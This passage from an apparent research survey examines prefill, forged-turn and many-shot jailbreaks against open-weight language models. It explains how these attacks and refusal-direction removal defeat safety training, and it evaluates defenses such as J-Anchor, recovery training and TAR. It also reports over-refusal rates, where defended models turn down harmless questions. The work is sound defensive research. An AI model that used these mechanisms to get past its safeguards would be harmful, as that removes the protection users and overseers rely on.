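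The evidence suggests that a model given a prefill still represents the request's harm internally but no longer refuses. Yang and colleagues tracked harm recognition and refusal with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates how a model's activations at one layer affect its eventual output, and so translates them into words. They measured a "refusal signal" from the activations associated with words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a "harmfulness signal" from those associated with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", then followed both signals token by token.

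The refusal and harmfulness signals both weakened over the course of the prefill. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless conversations, but the harmfulness signal was still above that level and remained detectable as the model wrote its reply. In failed attacks, the refusal signal recovered more strongly during the reply.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a similar split in four models from three families. Under a prefill, refusal fell to chance, but a classifier that read the models' activations still gave the harmful requests scores of 0.91 to 0.98, about the same as for requests the models refused. Part of this result is guaranteed, because a chat model's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so a prefill added after the request cannot change the activations on the request itself. The measurements along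 the prefill are more informative, because the activations there could have stopped indicating harm and apparently didn't.

The same work also tested how the prefill lowers refusal. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it computes the next one. Blocking some of the early attention from the reply to the prefill raised refusal from 3% to 24%, while refusal was 1% when a comparable amount of other attention was blocked. So the prefill acts partly through this early attention, but blocking it did not restore most of the lost refusal.

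### Restoring the refusal signal

Yang and colleagues built a defense, also called J-Anchor, from their finding that the refusal signal is strong before the prefill and fades along it. The defense records the early value and pushes the signal back up. It changes the activations as the model runs, but not the weights.

It starts with a set of directions in the model's activations that correspond to refusal words. Let v be the activations at some token, as a vector, and u_i one of these directions, with length 1. The strength of the signal along that direction is

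c_i = (v / ‖v‖) · u_i

To make strengths comparable, the method subtracts the average μ_i found in 500 harmless conversations and divides by the standard deviation σ_i:

z_i = (c_i − μ_i) / σ_i

A score of 0 is thus the harmless average. The harmfulness signal gets a score in the same way. The defense then works as follows:

1. It reads both scores at the role token that opens the assistant's turn, after the request but before the prefill. This position is the anchor.
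2. It takes the larger of the two main scores at each of three selected layers and averages them. If the average is 0.75 or less, it treats the request as harmless and does nothing more.
3. Otherwise it sets a target for each refusal direction, T_i = ρ × max(r_i, h), where r_i and h are the refusal and harmfulness scores at the anchor and ρ is 2 or 3, depending on the model.
4. At every token of the prefill, it raises any refusal score that is below a positive target, by replacing v with v + ‖v‖ × Σ σ_i × max(T_i − z_i, 0) × u_i.
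5. While the model writes its reply, it makes the same correction, but only for a refusal score that has dropped below its own value at the anchor.

For example, if the refusal score at the anchor is 1, the harmfulness score is 2 and ρ is 3, the target is 2 × 3 = 6. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.5 by the end of the prefill, the correction is 5.5 standard deviations. Because the target uses the larger of the two scores, a high harmfulness score can strengthen refusal even when the refusal score was low from the start.

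On Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, this reduced the success of the fixed prefill to at most 3.8% and of the 500-token prefills to at most 2.5%. On Qwen3-8B, up to 11.5% of the 500-token prefills still worked, down from 91%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. On one set of safe questions that sound dangerous, refusals stayed at 7.6% for Llama and rose from 12% to 16% for Gemma. The largest increase on either of the two sets was about 5 points. Scores on two mathematics tests stayed close to those of the undefended models.

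Yang and colleagues applied the same kind of correction along random directions to test whether the refusal signal matters or any disturbance of the activations would break the attack. On Llama, the fixed prefill still worked on half of the requests, compared with 1% under J-Anchor, and the results for the two Qwen models were similar. But on Gemma, random directions worked almost as well as J-Anchor, holding the attack's success rate to 0.3%. The evidence that the refusal signal specifically matters is therefore good for Llama and the Qwen models but weak for Gemma.

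The attacks were also fairly mild compared with those in the FAR.AI study described above. Each test used one prefill and one answer per request, and nobody designed a prefill to defeat J-Anchor. Forged earlier turns might be a particular problem because the anchor comes before the prefill but after the rest of the conversation, so a forged history could weaken the refusal signal before J-Anchor first measures it. The experiments covered only prefills, so we don't know how much this would matter.

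### Asking the model again partway through

Any-Depth Alignment uses the role token more directly. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of a harmful reply often made the model refuse at that point. They attribute this to refusal training, which repeatedly pairs these tokens with a decision about whether to refuse, so the tokens come to trigger that decision wherever they appear.

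The first version of the defense needs no training. At regular intervals, the serving code copies the reply so far, inserts the role tokens into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the code stops the original reply and returns the refusal instead. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

The second version inserts the same tokens but doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It feeds the activations at those tokens to a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum and flags the reply if the sum is high enough. Zhang and colleagues trained one classifier per model on harmless and harmful conversations, taking a reading every 25 tokens. It was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out conversations. Readings from the last ordinary token of the reply were clearly less accurate. On Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless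 readings from that token became harder to separate as the reply went on, while those from the inserted tokens became easier to separate. This fits J-Anchor's finding that the harmfulness signal weakens along the prefill. The information is still in the conversation, and the role tokens seem to gather it.

The first version raised Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate against 500-token prefills from around zero to between 79% and 94%, depending on the set of requests. The classifier version raised it to between 99.7% and 100%, and refusal rates stayed close to 100% across models for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. With the first version, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

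A long harmful prefill is fairly easy to recognize, though, because it contains so much harmful text. IBM's Granite Guardian, a separate filter model, caught 96% to 99.6% of the same 500-token prefills. The classifier version's main advantage is that it uses less time and memory. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes however long the reply is, because it reuses computation the model has already done. A separate filter about the same size as the model needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token reply.

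It is less clear how many harmless requests the defense blocks. Zhang and colleagues report that on Gemma 2 the classifier flagged 0.4% of safe questions that sound dangerous, and at most 1.8% of the questions in seven ordinary benchmarks. When Yang and colleagues tested the defense as a rival to J-Anchor, Gemma 4 refused 60% of the same kind of safe questions, up from 12% without the defense, and Qwen3.5-4B refused 41%, up from 6%. No classifiers were available for these two models, so they trained new ones, but refusals also rose from 4% to 21% on Qwen3-8B with the original classifier.

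Much of this disagreement comes from the judge, the language model that decides what counts as a refusal. When Yang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a different judge, the figure for Gemma 4 fell from 60% to 13%, compared with 9% without the defense, and the figure for Qwen3-8B fell from 21% to 3%. Under this second judge, Any-Depth Alignment's classifier refused slightly fewer of these safe questions than J-Anchor on all four models. It still seems to have reduced mathematics scores, which fell by 3 to 12 points on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-4B with the newly trained classifiers. The evidence that both defenses stop the tested prefills is much stronger than the evidence about which interferes less with ordinary use.

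### The weights and the serving code

J-Anchor adjusts activations while the model runs, and Any-Depth Alignment inserts tokens and stops replies. Both defenses are part of the serving code and leave the weights unchanged, so an attacker who downloads the weights can run the model without either defense.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider their method most realistic for servers and closed APIs. A developer could build J-Anchor's corrections into the model's published architecture, but the operator could remove them, just as they could remove a signature verifier.

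A company that hosts open weights has access to the activations, so it could run either defense. Instead of banning prefills, it could let customers use them for ordinary purposes and stop only the replies that turn harmful.

For downloaded weights, the experiments matter because J-Anchor and Any-Depth Alignment recognize dangerous requests using knowledge the model already has. J-Anchor's harmfulness score and the refusals in the first version of Any-Depth Alignment come from the model's own computation, and the trained classifier in the second version is a weighted sum of the model's activations. These activations remain informative after some further training of the weights. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on harmful examples, their classifier still caught about 90% of harmful prefills.

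The weights therefore contain a usable signal of harm when the model complies. An ordinary model responds too weakly to that signal once someone else has started its reply, and both defenses rely on the serving code to make up for this. To protect against an operator, a developer would have to train the model itself to refuse partway through a reply, without help from the serving code.

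## The case for training the weights to resist forged turns

Training is the one defense against forgery that stays with a model when someone downloads it. Unlike a signature check or a filter, a learned tendency to refuse partway through a reply is stored in the same parameters that produce the model's useful answers, so an operator has to alter the model to remove it.

The training is worth doing even if some attacks can still defeat it. Forging a turn takes almost no skill, and the prefills that Struppek and colleagues tested worked on nearly every recent open-weight model. If training made models resist forged turns, attackers would need a harder method. It would also protect the customers of hosting companies that accept prefills or client-written histories, without any effort from those companies.

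People who hold this view can also explain why models fail now, and the explanation suggests a remedy.

### Why refusals depend on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of its reply, a problem the paper calls shallow alignment. In the paper's tests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

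They then prefilled the replies of base models, which have had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 7B and from 85% to 1% for Gemma 7B. Base models learn from ordinary text that people who apologize and decline don't go on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only to begin its replies with a refusal. A harmful prefill exploits the same tendency to continue a reply as it began, by starting the reply with compliance instead.

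To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models on a set of harmful answers. At each token they computed the KL divergence, which measures how much a chat model's next-token probabilities differ from its base model's. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted the next token much as their base models did.

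An extreme case shows why this is enough to pass an ordinary safety test. Let h be a harmful answer to request x, with first token h_1. The probability that the model writes the whole answer is

P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(rest of h | x, h_1)

If training pushes the first factor to 0, the product is 0 and the model never gives the answer, even if the second factor is still 1. But an attacker who supplies h_1 skips the first factor, and if the second is still 1, the model always completes the answer.

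Neither of the usual training methods does much to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. In supervised fine-tuning, people write the example replies, and they don't naturally begin by helping and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for replies it generates itself. Once it opens with a refusal nearly every time, it almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalizes it for continuing one.

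### Training on harmful openings

Qi and colleagues' remedy is to write the missing examples. Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a developer wanted a model never to explain how to bake bread. With the same notation as before for role tokens, one training example would be

U ⊕ "How do I bake bread?" ⊕ E ⊕ A ⊕ "Start by mixing the flour" ⊕ "I can't help with that." ⊕ E

The model learns to predict the refusal but not the opening before it. The text is incoherent, so such examples rarely appear in ordinary training data.

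In general, let x be a harmful request, h a harmful answer to it, h_≤k the first k tokens of that answer, and r a refusal. Let x′ be a harmless request and y′ the answer that the model gave before this training. The training then minimizes the average of

α × [−log P(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(y′ | x′)]

The first part is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability after the harmful opening. The second part keeps the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise they drew k at random from 1 to 100. They applied this to the finished Llama 2 7B chat model because they didn't have access to Meta's training process.

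The success rate of 5-token prefills fell from 42% to 2.8%, and that of 40-token prefills from 57% to 4.5%. Other attacks also became less effective. The success rate of adversarial suffixes, strings that a computer search adds to a request, fell from 66% to 19% on one set of requests and from 37% to 18% on another. The model lost little general quality, at least on a test that compares its answers with an older model's, where its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

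These are large effects for so little training, but the test was easier than the attacks an operator can mount. The longest prefill had 40 tokens, well within the 100 that the training covered, while Zhang and colleagues used prefills of up to 2,500. Each request also got only one kind of prefill, the opening of a harmful answer. The attack success rate could be much higher over the 115 tries that Struppek and colleagues allowed.

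Still, the near-total failure of models released since 2024 is no evidence against recovery training (training on such examples) unless their developers used it.

Some evidence suggests that other kinds of training can also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a version that presents examples in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe replies about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version. It also resisted prefills better.

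### Pushing the refusal up and the harmful answer down

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, looked for a fault in the training method itself. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, uses pairs of a safe and a harmful reply and trains the model to widen the gap between their probabilities. Let r_s be the factor by which the safe reply's probability has changed since training began, and r_h the factor for the harmful reply. The force with which DPO pushes up the safe reply is proportional to

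r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

where β is a setting, 0.5 in these experiments. At the start both factors are 1 and the expression is 1/2. Suppose the safe reply then becomes twice as likely and the harmful one a hundred times less likely. The expression drops to 0.1 / (1.41 + 0.1), or about 0.07, and the push nearly stops. But doubling may have taken the refusal only from one in a million to two in a million. DPO is satisfied once the gap is wide, even if the model is likely to write something else entirely.

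Zhao and colleagues therefore train on two separate goals, in a method they call DOOR. Its loss for each example is

−log P(r | x, h_≤k) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log [P(h | x) / P_ref(h | x)])

The first term is Qi and colleagues' recovery training, which keeps raising the probability of the refusal at full strength however wide the gap becomes. The second lowers the probability of the harmful answer h relative to its probability under the original model, P_ref. Lowering it without limit tends to wreck a model, so the logistic function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, weakens this term's effect once the harmful answer has become unlikely. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to words such as "cannot" that turn a reply from compliance to refusal. It finds them by comparing a safety-trained model with the original. If the safety-trained model makes a token 32 times as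 likely as the original does, that token gets a weight of 32^(1/5), or 2.

The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. In the multi-turn attack, another model leads the conversation step by step toward a harmful request. Circuit breakers are an earlier defense that trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text.

| Training | Prefill success | Multi-turn success | Refusals on XSTest |
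|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 54.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Recovery training alone | 7.1% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8% | 21.3% | 40.4% |

Recovery training accounts for most of the improvement against prefills, and the two later refinements add a few points. Recovery training alone cut the success rate of prefills from 35% to 1% on the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

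Zhao and colleagues' training did almost nothing for Llama against the multi-turn attack, where circuit breakers, a mediocre defense against prefills, did best. They suggest that their training was weak here because it contained no multi-turn conversations. A model trained to resist prefills may therefore still be vulnerable to manipulated conversations. Llama 2 7B in its original form had the opposite weakness. It completed none of Microsoft's 11 tasks after a forged earlier turn, but prefilling five tokens was enough to make it comply with 42% of Qi and colleagues' requests.

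### Thinking before answering

A model could also use its reasoning to catch a harmful request before replying. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize their intended answer in one to five sentences, compare the summary with written safety policies, and then answer or refuse. The summary usually reveals what the user wants, even when clever wording hides it in the request.

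Cao and colleagues built about 80,000 training examples, though 500 worked nearly as well. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe replies, averaged over plain requests and seven kinds of jailbreak, rose from 65% to 96%. With reinforcement learning, it reached 99.6%. Those figures come from a judge that was not used in training. They also report that the model trained without reinforcement learning resists prefills better than the original.

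But the draft may contain the harmful content. Cao and colleagues propose that providers hide it with a filter, which does not stop an operator. Their reinforcement learning version suits open weights better because it also rewards the model for keeping the draft safe. An operator can still write both the draft and the check in the model's place. Prefills got past GPT-OSS in a similar way when its reasoning was left empty. The training protects downloaded weights only if the model still refuses after a forged check has approved the request.

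Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They accept that a reply's first few tokens determine the rest, so they train the model to use those tokens for an explicit decision. At each turn, the model assesses what the user wants, writes down whether it will comply or refuse, and then replies. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision at the end of a conversation. Over five sets of multi-turn attacks, the average share of safe replies rose from 60% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46% to 93% for Qwen3-8B.

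When they then forced the decision to "comply", the untrained models gave harmful replies but the trained ones still mostly refused, so the training had changed more than the decision. They also forced the decision to "refuse" and prefilled the beginning of a harmful reply after it. A few prefilled tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama resisted short prefills well but gradually failed as they got longer. The trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than the untrained one, and the difference disappeared with longer prefills.

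Ma and colleagues say that their defense fails against an attacker who can write as much of the assistant's text as they like. Their threat model, the set of powers they assume an attacker has, covers only the user's turns. That assumption is reasonable for a hosted chat service, but for downloaded weights it leaves out the operator. The 90% and 93% are therefore weak evidence of how safe these models would be after release.

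### Several independent ways to refuse

A different weakness prompted Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. In many models, removing a single direction from the internal activations stops most refusals, and jailbreak prompts tend to weaken that same direction. They wanted a model that would still refuse if one of these internal supports failed. Their training repeats three steps ten times:

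1. Find a direction in the activations whose removal stops the model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction and all those found earlier. If v is the vector of activations at some token and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions found so far, v becomes v − QQᵀv.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to the original's.

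Each round forces the model to learn a new way of refusing. With all ten directions removed, only 1% of harmful requests to Llama 3 8B succeeded. In a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round, 97% succeeded.

Six jailbreaks that work through the user's message had an average success rate of 1.6% across five models. Prefills succeeded more often. Coalson and Hong tested openings of 5 to 25 tokens, and the training cut the average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. After training, the rate never exceeded 5.5% for three of the five models, but it was between 83.5% and 87.5% for Llama 3 8B. Without that model, the average would be about 6%.

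Llama 3 8B was also the model that did best against the six prompt attacks, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time. Having many internal ways to refuse evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use them in the middle of a reply. That makes some sense, because the refusal always came first in the training examples. But the same was true of the three models that resisted prefills well, and Coalson and Hong don't explain the difference. They say that control over the start of the reply is a different threat model from the one they designed for, and conclude that some models may need training aimed at prefills.

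Low success rates for jailbreak prompts are a poor guide to how a model will behave once someone has downloaded it, so the best evidence for training models to resist an operator comes from studies that considered prefills. Zhao and colleagues treat prefills as their main threat, and Qi and colleagues note that people who run open models control how those models generate text.

### Long forged histories

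A prefill gives the model one harmful passage to continue, whereas a long forged history gives it a pattern. Anil and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), measured how the pattern's influence grows with its length. Let n be the number of invented exchanges in which the assistant complies, and p the probability that the model then gives a particular harmful answer. The relation is roughly a power law:

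−log p = C × n^(−a)

The left side is large when the answer is improbable and shrinks toward 0 as it becomes certain. Taking logarithms again gives

log(−log p) = log C − a × log n

which is a straight line if we plot it against log n. Its height depends on C and its steepness on a. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model for safety shifted the height (the intercept) more than the steepness (the slope). The trained model began further from compliance, but each added exchange still moved it toward compliance at nearly the old rate.

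Suppose a is 0.5 and C is 10, and an attacker wants −log p to reach 1, which with natural logarithms means a probability of about 37%. Solving for n gives

n = C^(1/a) = 10² = 100

so the attacker needs 100 forged exchanges. If safety training doubles C to 20, the attacker needs 20², or 400. Doubling C always quadruples the number when a is 0.5. Suppose instead that training left C at 10 but halved a to 0.25. The attacker would then need 10⁴, or 10,000 exchanges.

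At 200 tokens each, 400 exchanges come to 80,000 tokens, which many current models accept in a single input. Ten thousand exchanges would come to 2 million tokens, too many for most models. An operator can therefore overcome training that raises C by copying in more text, but training that lowers a could make the attack too long to fit in the input.

It is hard to lower a without doing damage, because the same ability lets a model learn from examples in the conversation. Developers rely on it when they show a model a few sample answers before the real question. The training would have to weaken the pattern's influence for harmful requests without changing it for others.

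W-DOOR is weak evidence that this might be possible. In Zhao and colleagues' multi-turn tests, attacks on models with most kinds of training tended to succeed more often as conversations got longer, while models trained with W-DOOR resisted better in longer ones. They suspect that W-DOOR's weighting encourages refusal after a longer stretch of harmful text. But the conversations had only 2 to 10 turns, which is too narrow a range to establish a trend. Ma and colleagues got much larger gains by training on multi-turn attacks, but the model wrote its own replies in those conversations. We can't tell from either result how a model would respond to hundreds of forged replies.

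### What the training costs

The most common drawback is over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests. The evidence conflicts on how much of it recovery training causes. Zhao and colleagues found no increase on XSTest, a question set that includes safe questions that sound dangerous. When Coalson and Hong tested recovery training for comparison with their own method, some of the models became almost unusable on the same kind of question. The table gives their figures before and after recovery training. Jailbreak success is the average over their six prompt attacks, and the conversation score runs from 0 to 10.

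| Model | Jailbreak success | Safe XSTest questions answered | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14% → 2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% → 2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41% → 3% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48% → 40% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29% → 9% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

The training barely made Gemma 2 9B safer, though the model kept its conversation score and answered every question. The other four models became safer, but their conversation quality fell, and three of them also refused more questions. All five still answered at least 95% of ordinary requests, so the refusals were mostly to questions that sound dangerous.

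The comparison is somewhat unfair to recovery training because Coalson and Hong included 200 XSTest questions in the training data for their own method but not for the recovery-trained models. The test also used only 50 questions, but a drop from 98% to 26% is too large to put down to chance, and the loss in conversation quality has nothing to do with XSTest. Qi and colleagues saw only a small loss on Llama 2 7B, which suggests that much depends on how a developer carries out the training. Small losses therefore seem achievable but not guaranteed.

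Part of the over-refusal may come from a flaw in the training examples. Recovery training cuts a harmful answer at a random point and follows it with a refusal. The first few tokens are often harmless, such as a title or a greeting, so early cuts may teach the model to break off after harmless openings in general. Zhao and colleagues suspect this and propose choosing the cuts more carefully. They also found that over-refusal often declined with further training while resistance to prefills held.

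Methods that use explicit reasoning vary in the same way. Ma and colleagues' training raised refusals of safe XSTest questions from 10% to 20% on Llama 3.1 8B when the reward depended only on the decision, and from 7% to 26% on Qwen3-8B. Cao and colleagues' models refused fewer harmless requests than before, perhaps because drafting makes innocent requests easier to recognize as well as harmful ones. Their Llama model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 62% to 60%, or to 58% with reinforcement learning. Writing the draft also takes time, though a variant that skips it for ordinary questions removes most of the delay.

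In 2024, Jiang and colleagues found that adversarial training (training on examples of the attacks) protected a model well but significantly reduced its performance.

Training against forgery could also harm people who edit a model's text for good reasons. A developer might prefill the first bracket of a data file, and a novelist might rewrite half a scene and ask the model to continue. Recovery training includes many examples of breaking off after an opening the model would not have written. In Qi and colleagues' version, the harmless answers all came from the model, so there were no examples of continuing someone else's harmless text. A standard over-refusal test wouldn't detect any such harm, because it uses plain questions with nothing prefilled.

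### Doubting the author or judging the content

The problem with edited text arises because training against forgery can teach a model either to doubt that it wrote a turn or to refuse harmful help no matter who wrote the turn. In the recovery examples, the harmful openings are also the ones the model wouldn't have written, so either lesson would lead it to refuse at the right moment. Good results on prefills taken from harmful answers therefore don't show which lesson the model learned.

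If an attacker copies every cue that a model uses to judge authorship, the model can't distinguish the forged conversation from a genuine one, so it will help after the forged conversation if it would have helped after the genuine one. An operator is well placed to copy these cues because they can run the model to test whether a forged turn passes as natural, and rewrite the turn until it does.

A perfect forgery gains the attacker nothing if the model decides whether to refuse based on content, because it would have refused after the genuine conversation too. The model needs to recognize that the next part of its reply would be harmful and then refuse, whether or not it detects the tampering. Work on J-Anchor and Any-Depth Alignment suggests that models often recognize when their next words would be harmful.

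Doubting who wrote a turn can still catch careless forgeries, and on a hosted service it could prompt the provider to check its records. Some forgeries are also hard to disguise. A safety-trained model rarely writes instructions for a weapon, so their presence in one of its earlier turns is good evidence that someone else put them there. But to use that evidence, the model has to recognize the instructions as harmful, and at that point it can refuse without considering who wrote them.

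A forged turn is harder to resist when it contains nothing harmful and only leads up to the request, as in Microsoft's attack. The model could well have written such a turn, so it has no reason to doubt it. Judging by content still works if the model gives its own earlier turns no authority, so that an apparent promise to help doesn't make a dangerous request acceptable.

This training makes the model less helpful where context legitimately matters. A question about a toxin may deserve a fuller answer if the conversation shows that the user works in a poison-control center, but an operator can forge that context as easily as any other. A model that must resist its operator therefore can't rely on claims about the user in the conversation when deciding whether to give dangerous details. It can still explain symptoms and treatment, which are safe to share with anyone.

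## The case that editing the weights makes resistance to forgery moot

Training a model to refuse after a forged turn helps only if the attacker leaves the trained weights as they are. An attacker who runs the model can instead change the weights so that it stops refusing, then make the request in an ordinary conversation with no forged turns. If that is easy, training against forgery looks moot, because the attacker can remove the refusal behavior it reinforces.

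### Two ways to remove refusals

In fine-tuning, the attacker continues the model's training with their own examples, such as conversations in which the assistant answers harmful requests. The other main form of weight editing involves no training. In many models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the internal activations, the weakness Coalson and Hong tried to fix. An attacker with the weights can estimate this direction and edit the weights so that the model stops using it. Practitioners call this abliteration, though "direction removal" describes it better.

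Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's activations had only two coordinates, one for the topic of the request and one that triggers a refusal when large. After the edit, the second coordinate is always 0 but the first is unchanged, so the model answers the request as it would a harmless one.

Fine-tuning is more powerful because it can also teach the model something new, but direction removal is easier. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defense, identifies public editing tools as the easy way to get a model without refusals.

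### Safeguards designed for tampering

Researchers have tried to build refusals that survive fine-tuning. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates the attack during training. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples for several steps and measures how strongly the copy then prefers harmful answers to refusals. The developer adjusts the original weights to lower that measure. If θ stands for the original weights, A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack A, and L for the preference for harmful answers, the training minimizes the average of

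L(A(θ))

over many simulated attacks. A second term keeps the model's behavior on harmless text close to what it was.

SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises this loss fastest, and let g_b be the same for harmless answers. An attacker who fine-tunes the model moves the weights by −η × g_h at each step, where η is a small number. To a first approximation, each step changes the loss on harmless answers by

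−η × (g_h · g_b)

If the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks point in similar directions, a training step toward harmful answers also makes the model better at harmless tasks. SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions, so every step toward harmful answers makes it worse at harmless tasks.

Both safeguards rest on the assumption that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) question that assumption in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. A model learns a lot of harmful material in its original training, so an attacker may only need to get past its refusals. Kuo, Smith and Yadav applied TAR and SEAM to Llama 3.1 8B, then tried a prefill, direction removal and both together. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on three sets of harmful requests.

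| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Direction removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None added | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None added | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
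| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM barely slowed direction removal, because its trap works through the gradient steps of fine-tuning and direction removal doesn't use any. The edit also did little damage to the model's knowledge. The unprotected model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68% to 67%.

TAR did better, but it is unclear how much better. The table shows 33% for TAR on HarmBench and 62% on AdvBench, but elsewhere Kuo and colleagues report 77% and 68% for what should be the same tests. The 77% figure fits their other results better, since five randomly chosen versions of the edit already reached 52%.

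TAR also removed much of the model's knowledge. Its MMLU score was 47%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so it had lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A model with less knowledge will also give worse answers to harmful requests, so this loss may account for some of TAR's low rates.

### One prefill against 96 edits

Prefills had little effect in the table, possibly because Kuo and colleagues tried only one, a generic promise to help that didn't mention the request. In contrast, they tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. They acknowledge that better prefills might do more.

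Other results suggest that they would do much more. Struppek and colleagues' best strategy on the same model reached 93% in five tries. Tailoring helps even simple prefills. In their tests of six large models, the generic promise worked for only about 20% of requests, but for 47% once it named the request. The two studies' different requests and judges explain some of the gap between 93% and Kuo and colleagues' 10% to 20%, but the generic prefill probably explains a large part of it.

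Kuo and colleagues' results change when the attacker gets only one version of the edit, chosen in advance on a separate set of requests. Against SEAM, that edit worked on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, far more than the single prefill did. On HarmBench, however, it worked on 8%, compared with 10% for the prefill. Against TAR on BeaverTails, the edit worked on 6% of requests and the prefill on 9%.

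An attacker can restore the advantage of editing with a little searching. With five edited copies chosen in advance, success rates against SEAM were between 69% and 95%. The attacker searches once and can then use the copies for any number of requests.

Prefills also sometimes work where editing does poorly. On a small Qwen model protected by SEAM, one generic prefill raised the success rate from 1% to 34%, while direction removal raised it only to 16%. Using both raised it to 63%.

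### Edited and prefilled models compared

Struppek and colleagues made a more even comparison, using copies of three recent models with the refusal direction removed. They gave each edited copy five tries per request and no prefill.

| Model | Any prefill strategy, 115 tries | Edited copy, 5 tries | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 75% | 78% | Edited, in 92% of pairs |
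| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 97% | 92% | Edited, in 86% of pairs |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning left empty | 100% | 98% | Prefilled, in 87% of pairs |

With only five tries per request, the edited copies did about as well as the whole range of prefills. Compared with the best single prefill strategy, which also had five tries, the edited copy did much better only for Qwen3-Next Thinking (78% versus 32%).

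The last column compares the quality of the answers. For each request, Struppek and colleagues took the most helpful answer from each method and had the language model GPT-5.2 judge which was clearer, more complete and more detailed. The edited Qwen models usually gave better answers than the prefilled ones, but for GPT-OSS the prefilled model usually did better. Tailoring the prefill to Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the share of comparisons that the prefilled answers won from 8% to 28.5%. Struppek and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and GPT-5.2 did not judge whether the answers were correct.

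These results show that editing the weights doesn't always serve an operator as well as forgery, so the strongest version of the claim that forgery is moot is false. An operator who wants detailed answers from GPT-OSS currently does better with a prefill. A weaker version can still hold, because even if OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS to resist every prefill, the edited copy would still have answered 98% of the requests, though probably in less detail.

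An attacker can also use an edited model to forge turns for a stronger one. Struppek and colleagues generated most of their prefills with a publicly available copy of Google's Gemma 3 27B that already had its refusals removed.

### Training against editing

One reply is that developers should also train models to resist editing. Kuo and colleagues propose Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART). During training, they repeatedly remove the refusal direction from a copy of the model, then adjust the original so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful answers.

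On the small model Gemma 3 1B, ART cut the success rate of direction removal from 93% to 49%. The rate for the generic prefill fell from 20% to 5%, and the rate for the two together fell from 96% to 67%. The model also refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from none.

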